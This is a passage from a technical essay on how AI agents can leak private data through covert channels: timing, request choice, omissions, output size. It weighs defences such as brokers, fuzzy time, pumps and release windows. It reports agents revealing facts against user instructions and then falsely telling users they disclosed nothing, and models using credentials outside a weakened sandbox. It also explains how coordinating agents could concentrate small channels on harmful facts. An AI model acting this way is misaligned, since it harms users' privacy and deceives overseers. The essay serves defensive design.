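| Allow only tools that read | 97% | 49% | 12.4% |
| Allow only approved tools | 97% | 49% | 10.4% |
| Clean the record after the agent has decided | 97% | 50% | 10.4% |
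| Make sensitive requests more general | 53% | 4% | 2.9% |
| Use a trusted local substitute | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Make no calls in advance | 44% | 34% | 8.0% |

A read-only rule prevents an abandoned call from deleting a file, sending an email or changing anything else. The rule doesn't protect privacy, because a search query reveals to the search company what the agent is looking for. Cleaning the record later doesn't undo this, because the company already has a copy.

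Two controls helped, both by changing the request before it could leave the operator's system. One replaced sensitive wording with more general terms, and the other sent the call to a local tool. With the live planner, the local tool also replaced calls that the agent went on to use, so almost nothing reached an outside service. Agents still completed about 79% of tasks under either control, compared with 83% when the software made no calls in advance. But the tools were simulated, so the test can't measure how much a user would lose if a local substitute replaced a real web search.

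Most of the information was in the words of the requests. In a test on nine tasks, the observer identified every subject from the search terms and tool names alone. It identified five from the destinations and tool names, and three from the tool names alone. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, the signal was the agent's choice of link. A filter that looked for personal identifiers made no clear difference, because a search about eviction may not contain anyone's name or account number. A set of labels modelled on FIDES did no better, with recovery of 13.1% on the 150 tasks.

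Advance calls cut the median completion time by 5.4% in a test with one search tool and by 12.3% when at least three calls ran at once, so an operator who turned them off would not lose much speed. But the agent would still make the calls the live planner needed, and the observer identified 34% of subjects from those.

### Refusals and omissions

An agent can also reveal a fact by leaving something unchanged. If it corrects a list of claims about a person by deleting the false ones, it confirms every claim it keeps, even though it has written nothing about that person.

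*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure on agents told to check for consent before sharing private records. Across three versions of those instructions, 54.7% to 75.6% of the sensitive items leaked. The instructions covered requests for information, but the agents treated the corrections as routine editing and did not ask for consent.

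Shim and colleagues built a defence called FlowSeal, which uses ordinary code to intercept every outgoing change. If the recipient is unknown, the code sends the change to a separate model, which checks whether it would reveal anything about the protected records. The defence therefore does not rely on the agent to recognise a disclosure. It reduced the rate of leaks through omissions to 2.3%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the rate was zero with FlowSeal and 34.7% with another defence.

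FlowSeal also often withheld information that it should have released. In tests where the owner of the records was willing to consent, agents with FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences.

A refusal can confirm a guess in the same way. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), two of three models refused harmless requests more often when the requests touched on a secret in the model's context. In all these cases, the outsider's guesses must include the right answer, so the method works for a diagnosis but not for a long random key.

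### Agents that have not read the fact

The agents in all these experiments had the private material in their context. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with others that had never read it, in 9,760 sessions with six models on invented websites. The sessions involved no attacker or planted instructions.

In a typical session, the agent looked up a fact about its user on one website and then did a task on another. For example, it read the membership list of the user's trade union and then registered the user for a local event. The user had told the agent not to give personal details to any website. The event's website let people register through the union, through several other organisations or without naming any organisation. All the options completed the registration, so the agent did not need to reveal the user's union membership.

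Agents that had read the fact chose the matching option in 61.1% of sessions. Agents chose that option in only 1.2% of sessions when the fact they had read pointed to a different one, so a general preference for the option does not explain the 61.1% rate. Agents that had read a fact took the neutral option in 31.2% of sessions, compared with 87.2% for agents that had not read any such fact.

The user's instructions partly explain these rates. Many tasks asked the agent to find the resources "most relevant" to the user or to use whichever route applied to them, which conflicts with a request to keep personal details private. Some agents might have behaved better with a clearer task. But in 18.1% of sessions the agent had noted that it must not share the fact, and it still revealed it in 56.7% of those. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user it had disclosed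 nothing.

If nothing an agent sees depends on a brokered key, the data-processing inequality implies that the agent's actions can't reveal the key, just as they can't reveal the fact it never read. None of these experiments tested a secret of that kind, so their high recovery rates are not evidence against brokers. The results do apply to everything that a broker leaves in the agent's context.

Agents also leaked a fact more when an earlier task required it than when it was merely on the page. Shahriar and colleagues measured leakage as the increase in choices matching the fact, compared with agents that had not read it. The increase averaged 70.7 percentage points when the task required the fact and 32.0 points when it did not. Agents wrote the fact into their running notes in 93.3% of sessions where the task required it and 25.5% of sessions where it did not. Once the fact was in their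 notes, they revealed it more than 80% of the time in both kinds of session.

This suggests that removing a fact is safer than telling an agent to ignore it, and an experiment on real shopping sites suggests the same. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 sessions on Amazon and eBay with three older OpenAI models. The user's messages mixed facts the agent needed with facts it didn't, such as a recent divorce in a request for glucose test strips.

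Agents often revealed the unnecessary facts through what they clicked. In one setup on Amazon, Roh and colleagues counted 905 clicks and similar actions that directly referred to such a fact, compared with 182 cases of typed text. But with the same model and agent software on eBay, they counted more cases of typed text (58) than clicks and similar actions (28).

In a small test with 13 user profiles, a warning not to use irrelevant information raised the number of disclosures per 100 actions from 58.9 to 86.0, possibly because it drew the model's attention to the facts it was meant to ignore. Removing those facts before the agent started prevented it from revealing them and raised the share of tasks completed by up to 17.9 percentage points. Removal only works for facts that the task does not require. For example, an agent buying glucose test strips has to order them, and the shop can then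 infer that someone may have diabetes.

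## What the remaining channels mean for a sandbox

The agent's context must contain the facts its task requires, so an operator can only narrow or slow the channels that might reveal them. Designers of secure computers tried this from the 1970s to the 1990s, and their results give some idea of the drawbacks.

A channel's capacity is the information in each symbol divided by the average time a symbol takes. Moskowitz and Kang use this formula to derive two ways of reducing capacity. A designer can make symbols take longer, or add noise so that each symbol conveys less. A designer can also stop two programs from sharing a resource at the same time, which closes the channel through that resource but leaves some of the resource unused.

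### A private clock for each program

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975). Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarise his proposal for timing channels. Each program would see a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. If a program computed for three seconds and spent two more waiting for a busy disk, its clock would advance by only three seconds. A second program could still keep the disk busy, but the first program's clock would not show the delay.

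Lipner doubted that this would be enough, because people can tell time without the computer. Someone with a wristwatch can tell a slow reply from a fast one. He thought designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing the timing channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in slides from Portland State University, 2007).

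The same doubt applies to an agent. A virtual clock could stop the agent from learning about a secret by timing a broker's replies. But a website that receives the agent's requests has its own clock and could still detect the delay.

### Fuzzy time

Digital Equipment Corporation built a less drastic version into the VAX security kernel, a system for running separate virtual machines on one computer. The technique, called fuzzy time, makes all the clocks available to a program noisy (Hu 1992). The company developed it in response to fast hardware channels, such as the shared connection to memory, through which two processors could communicate at more than 1,000 bits per second.

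Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* explains how the kernel holds back the events a program could use as a clock, including timer signals and the completion of a disk request. The kernel delivers them together at the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals, 20 milliseconds apart on average. A receiver that could have read 1,000 signals per second can then read only about 50. Each processor has its own random clock, so the sender also doesn't know when the receiver is reading. Using a wider range of signals recovers only a little of the lost rate, because the information in a signal grows with the logarithm of the number of possible signals.

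The kernel's developers said that fuzzy time reduced the memory channel to less than ten bits per second. They told Gray that they had written a sending program and a receiving program and measured how fast the pair could communicate. This showed that the channel could carry at least that much, but someone else might write a faster pair. Gray tried to calculate the true capacity but could not, because even a tenth of a second allows 2<sup>100</sup> patterns of use, too many for a computer to search. *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) predicted a remaining channel of roughly 50 bits per second at the same average interval. The two figures may describe different channels, but Trostle's is far above the 1 bit per second that the Defense Department considered acceptable.

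Fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor's capacity in the developers' benchmarks. Gray objects that this figure leaves out response time. Every disk request and its reply must wait for a tick. This could slow a database considerably, but the developers did not report by how much. The kernel also rounds the system clock to a tenth of a second, which makes fuzzy time unsuitable for some machinery and other real-time work.

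Gray estimates that the random intervals require more than 1,400 random bits per second. The designers settled for a weaker random-number generator to produce that many. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can undo much of the protection.

### Dividing the hardware

Gray proposed an alternative in which the processors take fixed turns using the memory connection. If a processor has nothing to do, its turn passes unused, so its activity doesn't affect the other processors' speed and the channel's capacity is zero. The hardware recovers some performance by switching at random between fixed turns and ordinary sharing.

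Gray assumes that the receiver can distinguish 100 levels of delay and gets 100 readings per second. With ordinary sharing all the time, the channel carries log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits, per reading. Its capacity falls almost in proportion to the share of time given to fixed turns. The table applies his model to a machine with four processors. The last column shows how much of the connection one processor can use when the others are idle.

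| Time spent on fixed turns | Channel capacity | Most that one processor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 664 bits per second | 100% |
| 50% | 331 bits per second | 62.5% |
| 90% | 66 bits per second | 32.5% |
| 98.5% | 10 bits per second | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | 25% |

Limiting the channel to ten bits per second reduces performance nearly as much as closing it completely, so a designer who needs a rate that low might as well use fixed turns all the time. The method also requires special hardware and protects only one shared resource, whereas fuzzy time is software and slows every timing channel in the system.

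In 2019, Ge and colleagues extended the approach of dividing resources by designing time protection for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache, the fast memory where Mullen's two programs on Multics would leave traces today. Before another group runs, the kernel clears any processor state it cannot divide, and it makes each switch between groups take a fixed time. Programs therefore have less cache, and the processor spends some time clearing state and waiting.

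### Making honest users wait

Noise can hinder honest users almost as much as it hinders a program trying to leak information. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a database that keeps copies of its data at several levels of classification. A change to a low-level record takes effect only if every user with a higher copy agrees. One of these users can therefore send the low user a bit by agreeing or refusing. The designer could hide the signal by making everyone sometimes refuse at random.

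Suppose 15 users are involved and each refuses 10% of the time. The channel's capacity then falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, by Moskowitz and Kang's formulas. But an honest user now needs almost five attempts to make one change, and the channel can carry about 0.7 bits in that time. If each user refuses 30% of the time, an honest user needs about 211 attempts per change, and the channel can carry 1.1 bits in that time, slightly more than the 1 bit per change it could carry without refusals.

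In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) tried to avoid this by adding delays that matter only when someone is trying to signal. They considered a low system that sends messages to a high one. The low system needs acknowledgements to know which messages got lost, but the high system can signal by choosing when to acknowledge.

The pump is a trusted device between the two systems. It stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the low system, and then delivers it to the high system. It delays each acknowledgement by a random amount, and the average delay follows the high system's recent response times. When the high system isn't signalling, messages enter the buffer about as fast as they leave, and the low system waits about as long as it would without the pump. If the high system slows down to send a signal, the average delay changes only gradually,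 and later acknowledgements become slower too. The random delay has no fixed maximum, because any delay longer than the maximum would be an unmistakable signal.

Kang and Moskowitz estimate that if the pump's buffer holds n messages, the channel's capacity is less than 1/n of an ordinary link's. For example, if an acknowledgement takes at least 10 milliseconds, an ordinary link could leak up to 100 bits per second, and a pump with a 100-message buffer would leak less than 1 bit per second. They based this limit on three ways to abuse the pump but did not prove that no better way exists. They expected almost no loss of performance in honest use but had not yet built or simulated the pump.

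A pump could suit an agent that holds private records and only takes in information, such as news reports or software updates. The sender would learn little about what the agent was doing from the timing of the acknowledgements. But a research agent has to send out questions, and the pump lets out only acknowledgements.

### Release windows for agents

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, apply several of these ideas to agents. They propose an operating system in which an agent must declare what a task requires before it starts, including the files it will read and the domains it will contact. The system then provides only the matching operations, such as fetching a document from one of those domains. A gateway outside the agent's environment acts as a broker, holding the credentials and making all outside contact.

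The proposal identifies four ways in which an agent could still signal to an observer: when it makes a request, how long its output is, whether it makes a particular request at all, and which of several acceptable summaries or wordings it chooses. Zhao and colleagues suggest four measures to limit these signals:

- The system collects outgoing requests and releases them in fixed time windows.
- The gateway sends output in blocks of a fixed size and fills any incomplete block with random data.
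- For highly sensitive tasks, the output must follow a template or use values from a fixed list.
- The system limits how often the agent can make requests and how much it can send.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "covert channels cannot be completely eliminated" and aim to reduce them to slow channels that an operator can model and monitor. AgenticOS is a concept, so there are no measurements of how much would still leak or how much slower agents would run. The researchers expect the extra checks and fixed windows to add delay, and existing programs would not run in the agent's environment without changes.

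Each measure leaves something visible. Padding hides the exact length of a message but not the number of blocks, and choosing any length from one to sixteen blocks can carry four bits. Sending sixteen blocks every time would close that channel but add much more traffic. A template removes the choice of wording, but the agent still chooses what to enter in each field. A template also can't hold the text that the developer's agent submits for translation, because that text differs every time.

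The design also gives agents a trusted clock, which they could use to time the gateway's replies. The clock in L3M leaves the same gap. The release windows cover only outgoing requests, so the replies would need their own fixed schedule.

Fixed windows slow honest work as well as the leak. If the system releases at most one request per window and all requests look identical, an observer can learn only whether each window contained a request, which is at most one bit per window. The table compares how long three things would take at different window lengths. The honest task has 200 requests, each depending on the previous reply. The key is in the agent's context.

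| Length of window | One yes-or-no fact leaks | A 256-bit key leaks | The honest task finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 4.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 4.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 10.7 days | 8.3 days |

Longer windows slow the task and the leak by the same factor, so leaking the key always takes about as long as finishing the task. The operator can close this channel by sending a dummy request whenever a window would otherwise be empty. This resembles the defence that fetches pages an agent may not need, and the developer would have to pay for translations nobody wanted.

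No window length in the table protects the yes-or-no fact for more than an hour.

### Few bits and serious harm

Schroeder de Witt concludes more generally that a limit on how much information leaks doesn't necessarily limit the harm. The argument starts with Lampson's service and its owner but assumes that both can reason about the customer's data and know many of the same things about the world.

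Both can then work out which fact in a medical record would do the most damage. They may settle on the same one without discussing it, as two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city might each go to the main railway station. Economists call such an obvious choice a Schelling point. The channel then only has to carry the answer, without the record or anything to identify the fact.

If an operator could guarantee that no more than eight bits would ever leak, that would protect a random 256-bit key but not a patient's diagnosis. An observer who receives eight bits of the key still has 2<sup>248</sup> possibilities to try. A sender that understands the key can't do much better, because no short fact about its bits would narrow the search much. To learn the diagnosis, the observer needs only one of the eight bits.

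According to Schroeder de Witt, a small limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to send for its effect.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

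The first condition holds for most ordinary programs, which have no reason to leak a diagnosis rather than some other part of the record. But an agent may leak sensitive facts first without intending to, so a strategic sender may not be necessary. In the AgentTell experiments, agents revealed facts such as union membership through their choices, although no attacker was involved. These facts affected the agents' choices because they were relevant to the task, as sensitive facts often are.

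The second condition is hard to establish for a language model trained on a large amount of public text. Prompt injection makes it even harder, because an attacker who can put instructions in front of the agent can name the fact directly, so the two sides don't need a Schelling point.

The third condition depends on the secret. Ordinary capacity limits can be enough when the harm comes from disclosing a large archive. But if the secret is whether someone has a diagnosis that applies to 1% of people, its entropy is only 0.081 bits, so the channel would have to carry almost nothing to keep it secret.

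Even meeting the third condition doesn't guarantee safety. For example, a warning signal might get through a channel 14% of the time and otherwise look like silence. The channel's capacity would be about 0.078 bits per use, just below the entropy of the diagnosis. An agent that used it once per patient would still expose about one in seven patients with the diagnosis, and the observer would be certain about each of them. Schroeder de Witt presents the conditions as requirements for the inference and says elsewhere that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. An operator needs that stronger standard for a rare diagnosis.

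### Compression and the value of information

A sceptic could call all this ordinary compression, since the sender and receiver use shared knowledge as a codebook to fit a damaging fact into a short message. Schroeder de Witt partly accepts this, noting that classical capacity limits already allow for any code, but adds that the sender chooses which information to keep according to the harm it will do. This reply seems right, but it makes the claim more modest. Capacity theory is sound, and the error is to treat a limit on bits as a limit on harm. Moskowitz and Kang warned designers about a similar error in 1994 with their small message criterion.

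Quantitative information flow, Smith's field, already measures a leak by what an attacker can gain from it. Schroeder de Witt replies that its analysts decide in advance what is valuable, whereas strategic agents can choose the most damaging fact themselves, using shared knowledge that the analysts don't have.

That reply is less convincing when the analyst can set a limit that holds whatever the attacker values and whichever fact the agents choose. If the attacker's payoff can never be negative and the channel has k distinguishable outputs, observing the channel can multiply the attacker's best average payoff by at most k. Whatever action the attacker takes after a particular output, taking it every time without looking at the channel would earn at least as much on average as taking it only after that output. Each output therefore contributes no more than the best average payoff available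 without the channel, so all k outputs together contribute at most k times that payoff.

But the limit fails if the attacker loses something by acting wrongly. Say a blackmailer gains 100 by threatening a patient who has the condition and loses 10 by threatening one who doesn't. If 1% of patients have it, threatening people at random loses an average of 8.9 per person, so the blackmailer threatens no one. Given one accurate bit about whether each patient has the condition, the blackmailer threatens exactly those who do. The best average payoff rises from 0 to 1, and the limit can't allow for this rise because any multiple of 0 is still 0. The analyst can calculate the harm to these patients, but only by including the blackmailer's gains and losses in the model. Schroeder de Witt's warning therefore still applies to facts like a diagnosis, even though the field has the tools to express it.

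Better models might also help defenders interpret messages more accurately and find more channels. Schroeder de Witt thinks they would help the agents more. Defenders would mostly get better at monitoring and reducing channel capacity, which may not reduce harm, while agents would get better at finding channels and choosing what to send. The note does not measure either effect. Its more practical conclusion is that designers should limit what agents and observers can bring about, as well as what they can communicate.

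### Facts the agent never received

The strategic argument applies to a sender that has the confidential data, because a sender can concentrate a channel's capacity on the most damaging fact only if it knows that fact or has evidence about it. The argument therefore gives no reason to doubt the protection of a brokered key whose digits affect nothing the agent sees.

The protection is weaker for a fact that the agent can infer. In the earlier example of the withheld diagnosis, the agent could reveal in one bit that the pharmacy receipt exists, which would give an observer the same 48% estimate. To make the third condition hold, an operator would have to consider everything in the context related to the diagnosis.

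The agent also learns properties of a key by using it. When the service accepts a request, the agent learns that its user has an account there. When a deletion request succeeds, the agent learns that the key permits deletion. Each of these facts fits in one bit, and an attacker choosing a company to target might value them more than a few digits of the key.

Limiting leakage does not stop the broker from carrying out a harmful request for a hijacked agent. An operator also has to limit what the broker is authorized to do, which fits the note's advice to consider outcomes.

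All of this assumes that the agent cannot get around the broker and read the secret where it is stored. In tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, some models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. If the sandbox fails and a key enters the agent's context, the agent can leak the key through any channel that remains open.

### The channels of one brokered agent

The table uses the earlier example of the developer's coding agent and its brokered translation key. The agent also reads public web pages, and other people's programs run on the same computer. "Closed" means that the measure removes the signal if it works as intended.

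| Channel | State | Measure and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digits of the key in ordinary replies | Closed | The broker keeps the key out of the agent's view, which added a fraction of a millisecond per request in the CapSeal test |
| The key repeated in an error message | Partly open | A filter removes only the encodings it recognizes; sending a signature instead of a key closes the channel, but the service must support it |
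| Delays in replies that depend on the key | Closed | The broker gives every reply the same delay, so each takes as long as the slowest |
| Notes from earlier tasks | Closed | The operator wipes the agent's memory, so it forgets useful information too |
| Hardware shared with other programs | Slowed or closed | Fuzzy time slows the channel for 5% to 6% of processor capacity plus slower responses; fixed turns close it for one resource but leave capacity idle |
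| Exact time of a request | Closed | Fixed windows hide the time within each window, but every dependent request takes at least one window |
| Size of a request | Slowed or closed | Fixed blocks hide the exact size; making every request the same size closes the channel but adds traffic |
| Whether a window contains a request | Open | Dummy requests would close the channel, but the developer would pay for unwanted translations |
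| Which web page the agent chooses | Open | Fetching the linked pages as well hides part of the choice, but more than quadruples the pages fetched |
| Wording of the text for translation | Open | Fixing the text in advance would close the channel but leave the agent unable to do its job |
| Harmful use of the key through the broker | Limited | The broker checks each request against rules, which the operator has to write in advance and which may block legitimate work |
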